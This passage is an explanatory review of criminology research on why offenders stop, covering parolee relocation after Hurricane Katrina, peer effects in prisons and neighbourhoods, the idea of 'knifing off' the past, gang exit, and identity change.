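The American experiment Moving to Opportunity, which began in 1995, gave poor families vouchers to rent homes elsewhere. The Marshall Project's *You Can't Go Home Again* (2015) reports that the sons of these families were more likely to be arrested than boys in the control group. Kirk suggests this is because many of the Chicago families did not move far, so the boys may have kept their old friends. That is plausible, but these were children who moved with their parents rather than men leaving prison.

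### Fewer crimes, or fewer returns to prison?

Kirk had no arrest data, and a return to prison depends on the authorities as well as the parolee. American parolees can be sent back for a new crime or for breaking a rule of their supervision, such as by failing a drug test. If parole officers in Shreveport overlooked lapses that officers in New Orleans punished, movers would return to prison less often even if they behaved no better.

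Differences in supervision can easily affect return-to-prison rates enough to matter. The Cato Institute's *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* describes a change, starting in 2023, in how Illinois supervised people released after less serious offences. The share who returned to prison within a year fell by 9 to 10 points, about the size of Kirk's gap after one year, almost entirely because the state sent fewer people back for breaking the rules. In a 2026 comment on the same study, the Cato Institute reports no evidence that released prisoners' crime rates changed.

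After the storm, New Orleans had the same number of parole officers but many parolees had left, so each officer had more time to watch those who remained. Officers may therefore have caught more of their lapses, which would make moving away look better than it was. Kirk adjusted for the average number of contacts between officers and parolees, but that average doesn't measure how readily an officer sends someone back to prison.

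He also repeated the analysis using only people released after the storm, and the gap was even larger. This is good evidence that the gap wasn't caused by changes in courts or parole boards across the state between 2001 and 2005, but it doesn't account for differences between New Orleans and the places where people moved. The lasting gap is better evidence that the result wasn't just due to police in the new towns failing to recognise the movers, since a man who keeps offending is unlikely to escape notice for eight years.

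Work is a less likely explanation, although construction job openings reduced recidivism in California and a flooded region needs builders. Kirk adjusted for local wages and unemployment, and both were slightly worse where the movers lived.

The storm could also have helped people in ways that cannot be adjusted for. Bersani suggests that the towns that took in people from New Orleans may have been unusually welcoming, and government aid more generous than normal. At the 2011 seminar, Nancy La Vigne of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, suggested that some people may have moved to be with their families, whose support might then explain their success. Kirk had no data on whom people lived with. He also accepted that the storm had not completely removed selection, because people still had some choice about where to go, and he called for a randomised trial.

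### Too many parolees in one place

Katrina also scattered people who would otherwise have lived close together. Kirk used this in *A natural experiment of the consequences of concentrating former prisoners* (2015) to study how parolees affect one another. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the study compared neighbourhoods where the concentration of parolees changed sharply to neighbourhoods where it did not, and adjusted for social conditions, housing and earlier recidivism.

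For each additional parolee per 1,000 residents of a neighbourhood, a parolee living there was about 11 percent more likely to return to prison within a year. Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods* explains that this increase is relative, so a risk of 20 percent rises to 22.2 percent, not 31. The Marshall Project reports that, among equally poor neighbourhoods, 22 percent of parolees returned to prison where there was one recently released prisoner per 1,000 residents, and 34 percent where there were five. The two reports roughly agree, since raising 22 percent by 11 percent four times gives about 33 percent.

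Suppose two districts each have 100,000 residents, with 500 parolees in the first and 100 in the second. If 34 percent of parolees in the first district and 22 percent in the second return to prison, that makes 170 and 22 people, or 192 in all. If 200 parolees then move from the first district to the second, each district has 300, or three per 1,000 residents. The risk in both is now about 27 percent, and about 162 parolees return to prison. The total falls by 30, but the number in the second district rises from 22 to 81. Residents there would have reason to object, even though the region as a whole would be better off.

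Research in Ohio found a similar pattern. The Arizona Justice Project's *ASU criminologists examine why some parolees fail after release from prison* describes a study of Columbus, Cincinnati and Cleveland by Alyssa Chamberlain and Danielle Wallace. Former prisoners in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were more likely to commit new crimes when more former prisoners lived in the same neighbourhood. Parole officers may also watch such neighbourhoods more closely, so supervision could again explain part of the Louisiana result.

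If concentrating parolees in one place does harm, moving helps least when many other parolees move to the same place. The Swedish army may have run into a similar problem when it took delinquents away from their old friends and housed them with new ones. Kirk has proposed that cities swap parolees, with some moving from Washington to Richmond and an equal number moving from Richmond to Washington. Neither city would end up with more parolees, and the swap would also show whether leaving home helps when the concentration of parolees stays the same.

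### A trial without a hurricane

Kirk and colleagues tried something close to this in Maryland in 2015 and 2016. They recruited 30 men who were about to leave prison and came from either Baltimore or Prince George's County, which are about 40 miles apart. They chose some of the men by lot to move and offered them six months' free rent in the other place. In the first version of the trial, the control group got free rent in their home area. In the second, the control group got only a $100 gift card.

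The table shows how many men the police rearrested within a year. The 23 men in the last column of the first row were not part of the lottery. They had left prison just before recruitment began.

| | Offered housing elsewhere | Offered housing at home | No housing offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 23 |
| Second version | 2 of 8 | None in this group | 4 of 7 |

Kirk's 2020 article describes the difference in the second row, 25 against 57 percent, as a substantial effect, but the groups are far too small to support that. With one more rearrest among the men offered a move and one fewer in the control group, the figures would be 38 and 43 percent. None of the differences was significant by the usual tests, as the 2017 paper acknowledges. The two groups without housing also had very different rearrest rates, 22 and 57 percent, and the men offered a move in the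 second version, at 25 percent, did no better than the group at 22 percent. The second version was limited to men aged 18 to 45, though, so a higher rate might be expected.

The second version also cannot separate the effect of moving from that of free housing, because the men offered a move got both. Only the first version isolates the effect of moving, and police rearrested nobody in either of its groups, so the pilot provides no evidence that moving itself helped. Housing may have helped more, but evidence from other programmes is mixed. *The impact of supported accommodation on health and criminal justice outcomes*, a review of housing with support for people leaving prison, found fewer returns to prison and fewer parole revocations, but only one of the four studies that compared rearrests found a reduction.

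The pilot was more useful as a test of whether relocation is practical. Landlords worried more about whether the rent would be paid than about a criminal record, and three months of guaranteed rent was not enough to reassure them. The second version of the pilot guaranteed six months and tried to recruit only men who would seriously consider leaving, but only half of those assigned to move took up the housing. In 2017 the team was seeking funding for a full trial with three years of follow-up, but Kirk's case for relocation in 2020 still relied on the pilot.

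### Family and the rules on going home

People who move may lose their relatives' help with housing, money and finding a job. La Vigne based her objection to relocation on Urban Institute research that followed about 1,500 men and women after prison. Nearly all of them had someone to support them, and good family influences helped more than bad ones harmed. Kirk replied that some people have a brother or cousin involved with drugs, and that a programme could move a supportive family along with the parolee. The Maryland pilot allowed men to live with close relatives, but a mother with a job and a lease in Baltimore may not want to leave.

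Kirk also interviewed ten men for his book. One of them, Vernon, left prison after his third sentence sincerely wanting to change. He had become religious and went to drug treatment, but he relapsed in his old surroundings, and again after his fourth sentence. The hurricane then forced him out of New Orleans, and he has since avoided drugs and crime. Another man, Kenneth, also stopped offending after he moved to Texas, but Bersani notes that he felt isolated there and had insecure work. Others kept using drugs wherever they lived, and some stopped offending without leaving home.

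Kirk said in 2011 that most states, including Texas, legally required parolees to return to the county where they had lived before prison or where a court had convicted them. Louisiana was an exception, which is why a quarter of the earlier group could move away even before the storm.

The case for relaxing such rules holds even if the effect is smaller than 15 points. A parolee who wants to leave a place where he has failed several times has a good reason to, and Urban Institute interviews suggest that many want to leave. Letting him go costs far less than paying his rent elsewhere. The evidence gives much less support for forcing people to move, which Kirk also opposes. It also gives much less support for assuming that many would move if the rules changed, since about three quarters of Louisiana parolees still went home when they were free to live where they liked.

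## Less time with delinquent friends

The parolees who moved away from New Orleans lost their old friends as well as their old neighborhoods. Some criminologists think turning points such as marriage, a job or a move reduce crime mainly by cutting the time a man spends with people who offend, even if they give him nothing to lose.

The criminologist Mark Warr made this case in *Life-Course Transitions and Desistance from Crime* (1998). Warr used the National Youth Survey, in which about 1,700 Americans, aged 11 to 17 when it began in 1976, repeatedly reported their offences, their friends' offences, and how many afternoons and evenings they spent with friends. Warr analysed the fifth and sixth rounds of interviews, when the respondents were in their late teens and early twenties and some had married.

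After marrying, people spent much less time with their friends and had fewer friends who broke the law. When Warr compared married and single people with similar friends, most of the difference in offending disappeared. Warr concluded that marriage reduces crime largely by weakening ties to delinquent friends, whereas Sampson and Laub had stressed the tie to the spouse.

### How friends can seem to explain the effect of marriage

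Warr's argument relies on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another works through a third. Here is an invented example with 100 married and 100 single men.

| Sees delinquent friends | Married men | Of whom offend | Single men | Of whom offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 20 | 9 (45%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Seldom | 80 | 8 (10%) | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| All | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

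The share of men who offend is 19 percentage points lower among married men than among unmarried men. The gap is only 5 points both among men who often see delinquent friends and among men who seldom do. A researcher would attribute the other 14 points, or 74 percent of the effect of marriage, to how often men see these friends.

The same table could result even if friends had no influence on crime. Suppose that wives get their husbands to stop drinking, that drinking leads the men into crime, and that sober men stop going to the bar where their friends are. The men would then see less of their friends because they were sober. Time with friends would still seem to explain 74 percent of the effect, but a judge who ordered the men to avoid their friends would not reduce their offending.

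Poor measurement can push the estimate the other way. If one man in five in every cell of the table misreports how often he sees his friends, the gap between married and single men grows to 17.5 points among those who say "often" and 12.5 among those who say "seldom". Friends then seem to account for less than a quarter of the effect, although nothing about the men has changed. The National Youth Survey also asked people to describe their friends' behaviour, and someone who smokes marijuana may assume that his friends do too, which would make friends look more important than they are.

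Selection is also a problem, because Massenkoff and Rose found that arrests fell before the wedding and not after it. Men who are already giving up crime may be dropping their friends for the same reason. If so, marriage did not cause the difference Warr explains.

Other researchers later used the same two rounds of interviews to study who gave up marijuana. Losing delinquent friends strongly predicted quitting, but the results also fit the view that attachment to a spouse matters.

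### Learning, opportunity and the choice of friends

Offenders tend to have friends who offend, and there are three common explanations. The first is learning, in which a young man picks up techniques, contacts and attitudes from the people around him. The second is opportunity. The sociologist Wayne Osgood and colleagues argued in 1996 that trouble often starts when young people spend time together with nothing planned and no adult in charge, even if none of them is especially delinquent. The third is selection, in which a man who likes stealing cars makes friends with others who like it.

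These explanations predict different results if someone else separates a man from his delinquent friends. If he has learned from them, some of their effect should remain after they are gone. If they only gave him opportunities, his offending should drop as soon as he stops going out with them. If he merely chose friends like himself, his offending should stay the same, and he will probably find similar friends elsewhere.

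Selection probably matters more as people grow up and have more say over whom they see. Giordano, Cernkovich and Holland (2003) argued in *Changes in Friendship Relations Over the Life Course* that adults are less open to pressure from friends than teenagers are, and that people who want to stop offending can seek out friends who will help them. Changing friends may be part of how someone carries out a decision to stop that they have already made.

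Jennifer Copp and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Desistance from Crime during the Transition to Adulthood* (2020), which followed young people from Toledo, Ohio, from their teens into their twenties. Better relations with parents, friends who were less delinquent and seeing oneself less as a troublemaker were each associated with less offending. But these things tend to change together, and it is hard to tell from interviews a year or more apart which changed first.

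Work can also change who a person spends time with. In *Employment, Peers, and Life-Course Transitions* (2004), John Wright and Francis Cullen used data from the National Youth Survey and found that young adults with law-abiding co-workers had fewer delinquent friends and committed fewer crimes. This suggests that how much a job helps someone stay out of crime may depend on who else works there, though reliable people are also more likely to get jobs among reliable colleagues.

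People leaving prison may find it hard to meet such colleagues. Billings and Schnepel (2017), in *Hanging Out with the Usual Suspects*, note that most employers avoid hiring former prisoners, so the few firms that do hire them employ many of them.

### Company in custody

Young offenders do not choose whom they are locked up with, so custody is useful for separating the influence of peers from the choice of peers. Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen studied 8,216 juveniles released from 169 facilities in Florida over two years in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (working paper 2007, journal version 2009). Judges and officials send different kinds of offenders to different facilities, so the researchers compared youths who had been in the same facility at different times. Each facility's population changed as sentences began and ended, so one boy might arrive when it held many burglars and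 another when it held few.

Among youths with a burglary on their record, 18.5 percent faced a new burglary charge within a year of release. Eight more burglars in a facility of 50, an increase of 16 percentage points, raised this to 21.9 percent. Among youths with a record of serious drug offences, a 10-point increase in the share of drug offenders around them raised the rate of new charges for such offences from 32.6 to 35.8 percent. Bayer and colleagues found such effects for six of the ten types of crime they examined.

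Youths with no record of a particular crime were no more likely to take it up after serving time with others who had committed it. This gives little support to the popular idea of prison as a school where a shoplifter learns burglary. Time in the facilities seems to have strengthened the specialities youths already had, perhaps through new techniques and contacts or, for drug crimes, by reinforcing an addiction.

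The study also shows how misleading selection can be. When Bayer and colleagues compared youths across different facilities, peers appeared to draw newcomers into crimes they had not committed before. This effect disappeared when they compared youths within the same facility. The second comparison is better because the mix of peers within a facility was almost unrelated to the characteristics that predict reoffending, as expected if the timing of arrivals was close to random.

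In Denmark, Damm and Gorinas's *Prison as a Criminal School* also found that prisoners reinforced one another's existing criminal specialities but did not acquire new ones. But in France, Philippe's *Building Criminal Networks in Prison* (2024) found that each additional cellmate with a drug conviction raised the rate of return to prison for drug crimes by 7.1 percent in the year after release, and an additional cellmate with a property conviction raised property crime by 5.2 percent. This happened whether or not the prisoner had committed such crimes before. Sharing a cell is closer contact than sharing a building, which may be why the French prisoners took up new kinds of crime.

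Prisoners pass on attitudes to one another as well as skills. In *Breaking Bad*, a 2017 study of juvenile facilities, Stevenson found that youths committed more crime after release if they had served time with aggressive peers from unstable homes, even after adjusting for those peers' criminal experience and gang membership. The youths' attitudes also became more favourable to crime. Johnsen and Khoury (2024) review this research in *Peer Effects in Prison* and report that peers' experience and gang ties mattered in Stevenson's data only when the youths returned to homes near one another. This makes sense if people keep their attitudes wherever they go but can use only the criminal contacts who live nearby.

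Bayer and colleagues found tentative evidence of the same pattern in Florida's day programmes, where 94 percent of youths attended in their home county, compared with 27 percent of those in residential facilities. Exposure to peers with a record of the same offence increased car theft and robbery in the day programmes, but not in the sample as a whole. People who steal cars for money need buyers, and a programme that brings together car thieves from neighbouring districts may help them find one. The day-programme sample is small, though, at 1,226 youths.

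Johnsen and Khoury looked for such contacts directly in Norwegian records of 141,018 prison stays. They compared pairs of people who had overlapped in a prison with pairs who had been in the same prison a few months apart. Overlapping raised the chance that the two would later be suspects in the same crime by 38 percent. This is a relative increase, and any two prisoners are unlikely to offend together. For example, if 10 in every 10,000 pairs would otherwise have become suspects in the same crime, overlapping would raise that number to about 14.

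The overall effect on reoffending was small. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in fellow prisoners' criminal experience raised the probability of reoffending within five years by 1.5 percent, for example from 60 percent to about 61 percent, although the number of later charges rose by 6 percent. Norwegian prisoners have their own cells, and half of all stays last a month or less, so this may be close to the smallest effect that fellow prisoners can have.

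### Who is at home when a prisoner returns

Studies of custody measure the effect of gaining delinquent associates, but desistance depends more on losing them. Billings and Schnepel studied this among people returning to Charlotte, North Carolina. When a man comes home, some of his old associates may be in jail. He has no control over this, and it depends partly on chance, such as which judge heard their cases and when their sentences end.

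The researchers had no list of anyone's friends, so they counted people who had lived within a kilometre of the man before he went to prison, shared his sex and race, were within a year of his age, and were behind bars on the day he got out. Someone who stayed locked up for the whole following year counted as one absent peer, and someone released halfway through counted as half. The data cover 14,696 releases from jail or prison between 2000 and 2009, and police rearrested nearly half of these people within a year.

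Each absent peer lowered the probability of rearrest within a year by 2.4 percentage points. If the absent peer was a former partner in crime, the probability fell by about 12 points, enough to reduce a 50 percent risk to 38 percent. The published version, Billings and Schnepel (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

The results could be biased if neighbourhoods with many people in prison also differ in other ways, such as having more police. To check this, the researchers compared people released to the same small area at different times and repeated the analysis with false release dates up to a year too early or too late. Only the true date gave a significant effect. The effect also disappeared when they assigned people to random addresses. Adjusting for the share of local crimes that police solved made little difference, so it is unlikely that officers just had more time to catch people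 when fewer offenders were around.

The design still cannot fully separate learning from opportunity, because a man who cannot find a partner for a burglary may not commit one even if his attitude to burglary hasn't changed. The effect was weak in the first few months and grew after about seven, which suggests that old ties take a while to renew or to have an effect. People also seemed to commit fewer crimes with partners when more of their peers were away, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

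The influence of absent peers was strongest among people aged 25 to 45 and was not statistically significant among those aged 18 to 25, which does not fit well with the idea that friends have less influence on people as they get older. One explanation is that a teenager whose friend goes to jail has other friends to go out with, while a 35-year-old man drifting away from crime may have only one or two people left who could draw him back. The effects were also larger among people with shorter sentences and no previous time in custody.

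Other studies of what happens when an associate disappears give very different answers. Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Incarceration Spillovers in Criminal and Family Networks*, used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges send more defendants to prison than others. Sending a defendant to prison reduced the probability of being charged in the next four years by 51 percentage points for members of his criminal network and by 32 points for his younger brothers. A simple comparison that ignored which judge heard the case showed small increases instead, presumably because people whose associates go to prison are at higher risk to begin with.

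In *Incarcerate one to calm the others?*, Philippe (2017) tracked small criminal groups in France month by month. When one member of a pair was in prison, the other's arrest rate fell by 5 percent, but there was no change in larger groups. Philippe compared the same people over time and could not rule out that something else, such as a police operation, affected both members at once. The 51-point figure is hard to attribute to absence alone. It requires that at least half of the associates would otherwise have been charged, and it may include the effect of fear, since a man who sees his friend go to prison learns what could happen to him. The Charlotte estimate is a better guide to the effect of company because it concerns people who had just been in prison themselves and already knew that risk.

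### What is left for bonds

The people in Charlotte whose associates were away reoffended less, even though the absence had not brought them a wife or a better job. Losing bad company can therefore reduce crime without any new social bond. The evidence from parolees displaced by Katrina is consistent with this, although they lost more than their friends. So is Kirk's finding that parolees did worse where many other parolees lived nearby.

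By a rough calculation, friends could explain anywhere from less than half to all of the marriage effect, depending on which friends a man stops seeing. Sampson, Laub and Wimer estimated that marriage lowers the odds of offending by about 35 percent, which would cut a 50 percent risk to about 39 percent, a drop of 11 points. If marriage took a man away from one former partner in crime, the Charlotte estimate of 12 points would account for the whole drop. If it took him away from two ordinary neighbourhood peers, that would account for about 5 points. The comparison mixes Boston in the 1950s with Charlotte fifty years later, and a friend whom a man avoids is still easier to reach than one in a cell. Even so, the effect of friends is large enough to make Warr's explanation plausible, at least for men who had a regular partner in crime.

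The added effect of bonds is harder to measure, because a bond may be the reason a man stays away from his friends. Leonard, the Boston man whose future wife made him choose between her and his friends, chose her. A mediation analysis would credit his improvement to his seeing less of his friends, yet without the relationship he might have gone on seeing them. The Philadelphia and Phoenix data on ageing had the same problem, because the shares credited to friends and to relationships overlapped.

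The best sign that a bond can reduce crime is the fall in fathers' arrests soon after conception in Washington State. No one separated these fathers from their friends by sending the friends to prison or moving them to another city. The fathers may have begun to avoid their friends once they learned of the pregnancy, which arrest records would not show, but the child would still have been their reason for doing so.

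## What it means to cut off the past

Dropping old friends is one form of what criminologists call "knifing off". In 1946 the sociologists Howard Brotz and Everett Wilson used the phrase to describe how military life separates a recruit from his earlier experience. Sampson and Laub later applied it to marriage, work, moving house and even reform school.

The phrase became less exact as it spread. A recruit in 1943 lost his clothes, his address, his job and the company of his friends within a few days, whereas a bridegroom may keep all of them. Maruna and Roy (2007), in *Amputation or Reconstruction*, complained that "knifing off" had become common in criminology but remained poorly defined. Writers used it for escaping harmful places, harmful people and "even the past itself". A person can also lose a role or an opportunity, which makes at least five kinds of break:

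| What the person loses | Example | Who makes the break | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associates | He stops seeing the men he stole with | He does, or his wife, or a judge who jails them | They phone him, or come out of jail |
| Places | He moves to another city | He does, or a landlord, or a flood | He goes back |
| Roles | He is no longer the gang's driver | He does, or the gang | Others still treat him as the driver |
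| Opportunities | His new job keeps him busy at night | An employer, a family, a court | He loses the job |
| His former self | He no longer thinks of himself as a thief | Only he can | The old view of himself returns |

One event can cause several of these breaks but not others. A wife may separate a man from his friends even though he still lives on the same street. A flood may force him to move, but his friends may move with him. A study that records only that he "knifed off" his past cannot show which break mattered.

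### Criticism of the idea

Maruna and Roy wanted to keep the term "knifing off", but they wanted researchers to say which opportunities a person had lost instead of referring vaguely to his "past" or "circumstances". They also suggested treating knifing off as a matter of degree and reserving the term for extreme barriers. These two suggestions are hard to combine unless researchers say how extreme a barrier has to be to count.

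They also asked whether a break with the past is necessary or sufficient for desistance, and concluded it is not sufficient. Evidence from parolees displaced by Hurricane Katrina suggests it is neither, since many who moved away returned to prison and some who went home stayed out.

A more serious criticism is that the metaphor attributes the change to the break and leaves out whatever replaces the old life. Maruna and Roy argued that knifing off works best when a person has a clear "script" for a life without crime, an idea of what he will do and who he will be. Suppose two men leave the same gang, but only one has a plan, which is to train as a roofer with his cousin. On this view, the break is more likely to work for him, even though both men made the same one.

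People cannot remove their own memories, which makes it hard to cut away a former self. Many people who stop offending instead reinterpret their past, sometimes as the experience that now lets them help others. Criminologists call this kind of story a redemption script.

Writers have also used the same phrase for losses that do harm. Prison takes a man away from his accomplices, but he may also lose his job, his flat and his girlfriend, the ties that Sampson and Laub expect to keep him out of trouble. Yet some of the Boston men described reform school as a turning point. Being locked up can therefore help some men and ruin others, and the word "knife" doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

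### What defenders can reply

Sampson and Laub can answer much of this from their own text. They wrote of "new situations" that knife off the past, so in their theory the new marriage or job makes the break. They never offered knifing off as a complete explanation, since it is only one of their four features of turning points. They also didn't need the break to be permanent. By 2005 they were treating marriage as a condition that a man can enter, leave and enter again, with its effect on crime changing as he does. The Charlotte study of absent associates also supports their case, because it suggests that a break can do some good by itself, even if it is seldom sufficient.

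This defends the theory well, but it makes the phrase less useful. If marriage reduces crime partly by keeping a man from his friends, a researcher can just measure how often he sees them.

### Leaving a gang

Gang exit may be a less clear example of knifing off than the saying "blood in, blood out" implies. According to the saying, a member joins through violence and can leave only through violence or death. Scholars Strategy Network's *Urban Gangs Today* considers this out of date in many cities. It draws on 14 interviews in San Antonio, where the gangs were loose networks and people often left or switched between them without much trouble.

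Leaving a gang is also common. In long-running surveys in several American cities, most young members stayed only briefly. Decker and Pyrooz (2011) conclude that most leave through ordinary changes in their lives, without the help of a programme. For *Breaking the Bonds of Membership*, Decker and Lauritsen (1996) interviewed 99 active and 24 former gang members in St. Louis in the early 1990s. Some of the former members had decided to quit, and others had drifted away, in most cases gradually.

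Many people leave a gang but keep seeing its members. Kolb, Palys and Green, who studied women leaving gangs, cite earlier research that calls this a "grey area". Continued contact seems to make a big difference to how much crime people commit after leaving. *Changes in Personal Social Networks Across Individuals Leaving Their Street Gang* compares people who had dropped their gang associates with people who said they had left but still spent time with them. Those who had dropped their associates committed less crime than before and gained many more law-abiding contacts, while little changed for the others. Selection may explain some of the difference.

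Some people who leave a gang later rejoin. According to Phys.org's *Study on intermittency in gang membership* (2021), young people offended more after joining a gang than when they were outside one, and joining for a second time raised their risk of offending again. A study that stops following people when they first leave would count some who later rejoin as successes.

### Why an easy exit can be a poor one

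Megan Kang (2025) argues in *Weaker the Gang, Harder the Exit* that weaker gangs make it harder to give up crime. The paper draws on observation and 95 interviews with people affiliated with gangs in Chicago. In a report from a conference on the fracturing of the city's gangs, the Great Cities Institute (2019) said that the nature of gang violence had changed but policy towards it had not.

Chicago's older gangs controlled who belonged and how members behaved, so everyone knew who was in which gang and where its territory ended. A member who wanted to leave had to go through a difficult ritual, but afterwards everyone knew he was out. Over the past two decades the gangs have lost much of that control. A member can now leave by no longer taking part, but his departure has no clear date, and others may go on treating him as a member. Kang finds that people who leave this way struggle to get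 away from old ties and to find the jobs and relationships that might be turning points.

*Toward A Signaling Theory of Disengagement from Gangs* helps explain why a difficult exit might be useful. Only the member knows whether he really means to leave, and he has to convince his gang, his family, rival gangs and the police, who look for different things. Suppose 100 members say they want out and half of them mean it. If leaving requires taking a beating, perhaps 45 of the sincere men and 5 of the others will go through with it, so 90 percent of those who do are sincere. If leaving requires nothing, all 100 can say they have left, and a rival who believes them will be wrong half the time. A demanding job programme can likewise help employers tell who is sincere.

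Kang also describes how a man's efforts to avoid old associates and rivals can backfire by looking to his supporters like a lack of commitment. For example, he might miss work because the bus passes through a rival gang's territory. His supervisor sees only that he didn't turn up, and he may lose the job that was supposed to replace the gang.

A reputation for violence can also outlast membership. According to the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, Kang's wider fieldwork shows how young men become known as "shooters" and how that reputation makes it harder for them to leave violence behind. In terms of the table, these men may have given up the role, but other people haven't accepted that they have.

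Kang's explanation is plausible, and it corrects theories that consider only a person's readiness, opportunities and relationships. But interviews cannot show how many more people would have stopped offending under the old system. The threat of a beating also discourages people from leaving. Suppose 20 of every 100 members leave a strict gang and 15 of them give up crime, while 60 of every 100 leave a loose one and 24 give up crime. The success rate among leavers falls from 75 to 40 percent, but nine more people stop offending. Weaker gangs can therefore increase desistance overall even if each person who leaves is less likely to give up crime.

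### A man who left without a clean break

Roks (2025), in *I am No Longer Active, but I will Always Be a Crip*, describes how one man, whom he calls Jermaine, left a Dutch gang that borrowed its name and style from the American Crips. Jermaine went to prison for manslaughter in 1994. Prison separated him from his old life, but he met the gang's founder there and joined after his release.

He first tried to change in 2005, when he asked a prisoner aftercare organisation for help, but he could not find work. The next year an accident left his daughter in a vegetative state, and he returned to crime. In 2012 someone shot and killed one of his closest friends in the gang, and he began to withdraw again. Roks, who was studying the gang, helped him fill in forms for benefits and housing and sometimes gave him money for food.

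The old ties were hard to shake off because they were useful. Jermaine knew many people who could offer him illegal work but few who could find him a regular job. He did well on a work programme at a plant nursery, but couldn't complete it because paperwork for his benefits was missing. Early in 2014 he went back to see the gang's leader and did what he called a "protection project". That May he signed his first employment contract, as a youth coach. The offer came through someone he had met while giving talks at schools about his life in the gang.

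Jermaine gave up crime and most of his contact with the gang, but he never stopped calling himself a Crip. He once introduced himself to a university class by his gang name while wearing a tracksuit in red, the colour of the Crips' enemies, and explained that the tracksuit did not make him any less of a Crip. By 2023, when Roks interviewed him again, he had spent years working with young people, and his past had helped him win their trust.

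One case can show that a person can desist without cutting off his former self, but not how often this happens. Roks was also helping the man he was studying. Still, keeping part of the old identity is common. Bubolz and Lee (2021), in *I Still Love My Hood*, interviewed 30 former gang members and found that 25 kept traces of their gang identity in their symbols, manner or worldview. Because all 30 had already left, the interviews cannot show whether such traces make a return to the gang more likely.

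Jermaine's gang also had loose membership, so loose membership does not always make desistance hard. Roks notes that former members in the Netherlands did not appear in gang databases, that police no longer treated them as gang members, and that they did not run into rivals every day. The difficulty in Chicago may therefore come from loose membership combined with rivals and officials who cannot tell, or do not care, that a man has left.

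### When a break seems to help

The most consistent finding is that people need something to move to. *Tell Me Who You Hang With and I'll Tell You Who You Are* reports that, for people with a strong gang identity, time in a gang depends partly on whether they have friends outside it. *Juvenile Homicide Offenders* followed people who had killed while young into middle adulthood. Those who gave up crime after prison had avoided their old neighbourhoods and friends, but they also described supportive partners, steady jobs and a deliberate effort to stop. In Linnaeus University's *Tailored support and role models important to leave gang crime*, many people who had left gangs in Sweden said they needed someone who could show them what a new life looked like. All this evidence comes from observation or interviews, so selection may explain part of the pattern.

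The importance of choice is harder to judge. Conscripts and prisoners are sent away without a choice, and the break often doesn't help them, but the parolees displaced by Katrina seem to have benefited from a move they had not planned. Choice may matter more for whether a break lasts, since someone who never wanted to leave has more reason to return when he can.

The break from old networks also has to last. *Desistance from crime following substance use treatment* found that patients who left a social network of drug users had 2.87 times the odds of giving up crime, after adjustment for age, treatment and other differences. If 40 in 100 patients who stayed in such a network gave up crime, about 66 in 100 of those who left would have done so. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 43 to 83 in 100. Patients may also have left the network because they had given up drugs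 or crime.

Physical distance is only a rough measure of how far someone has moved away from an old network. Jermaine lived in Rotterdam, half an hour's drive from the gang's neighbourhood in The Hague, both when he was an active member and when he was trying to leave. For years he drove there a few times a month to talk to the gang's leader about crimes. He lived no further away in 2014, but by then he had a home of his own, a daughter he wanted to see and, from May, a job.

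## Change of identity and the decision to stop

Jermaine gave up crime while still calling himself a Crip. His case fits poorly with the view of some criminologists that people who stop for good first come to see themselves differently. Researchers call this change in outlook and self-image cognitive transformation. If it must come first, a job or a flat in another city will do little to help a man stop stealing while he still thinks of himself as a thief.

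### Openness, hooks and a new self

In *Gender, Crime, and Desistance*, Giordano, Cernkovich and Rudolph (2002) followed people who had been in custody as teenagers. In 1982 they interviewed all 127 girls in Ohio's only state institution for delinquent girls, and 127 boys from three institutions for boys. In 1995, when the respondents were about 29, the researchers interviewed 210 of them again and recorded life stories from 180.

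Neither attachment to a partner nor a stable job was significantly related to offending, but the results were in the direction Sampson and Laub would predict, and the sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect. Few respondents also had much to lose by offending. About a quarter were married, compared with 66 percent of the Boston men at a similar age, and 16 percent were both married and working full time.

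Giordano and colleagues then looked in the life stories for other ways in which people had changed. They had asked no questions about identity, so their interviewers are unlikely to have suggested the idea. They describe four changes, typically in this order:

1. The person becomes open to changing.
2. She meets a "hook for change", such as a child, a partner, a religion or a treatment programme, and comes to see it as incompatible with crime.
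3. She starts to build a "replacement self", a law-abiding person she would like to be.
4. She no longer finds crime attractive or relevant to her life.

The fourth change differs from Sampson and Laub's account, which assumes that the temptation to offend stays much the same while social bonds restrain it. If crime has lost its appeal, a person should stay out of trouble even after losing the spouse or job that helped her change. The rise in offending after divorce suggests that for many people crime never loses its appeal.

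Stacy, aged 31, had served three prison terms, eight years in all, for offences ranging from theft to assault. During an earlier parole she held two jobs but kept going to bars, and she said she had been trying to "live both worlds". She then spent three more years in prison for a parole violation she considered trivial. After her release she told Giordano that she was tired of that life, which is the first step. Her hook was her six-year-old son, with whom she now lived at her mother's house. She had always been known as a fighter, and she now used that reputation to order a drug-using relative out of the house. This gave her a replacement self as her family's protector. She also said she was "through with" her old life, which would be the fourth step.

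As the theory would predict, the two jobs had not been enough to keep Stacy out of prison. But she must already have had her son when she broke her parole, so that hook had failed once too. Giordano and colleagues can answer that she was not yet open to change. That may be true, but they could say the same whenever a hook fails, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Stacy had also left prison only recently, so it was too early to know whether she would desist.

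### Redemption and condemnation scripts

Shadd Maruna's 2001 book *Making Good* grew out of interviews with former prisoners in Liverpool. *The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice* (Maruna, Porter and Carvalho, 2004) describes how Maruna met former prisoners through one another, then compared people who had been going straight for at least a year with people who were still committing crimes and had no immediate plans to stop. People in both groups were about 30, had spent around three years in prison and had first been arrested at about 15. They told their life stories as if writing an autobiography, and two graduate students coded parts of the transcripts without knowing who had said what.

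The active offenders' stories followed what Maruna calls a condemnation script, in which poverty, addiction and stigma had already determined their future. A 33-year-old heroin dealer expected to be an addict until he died. The groups differed most when asked what they saw themselves doing in five or ten years, and one car thief had no plans but thought he might win the lottery.

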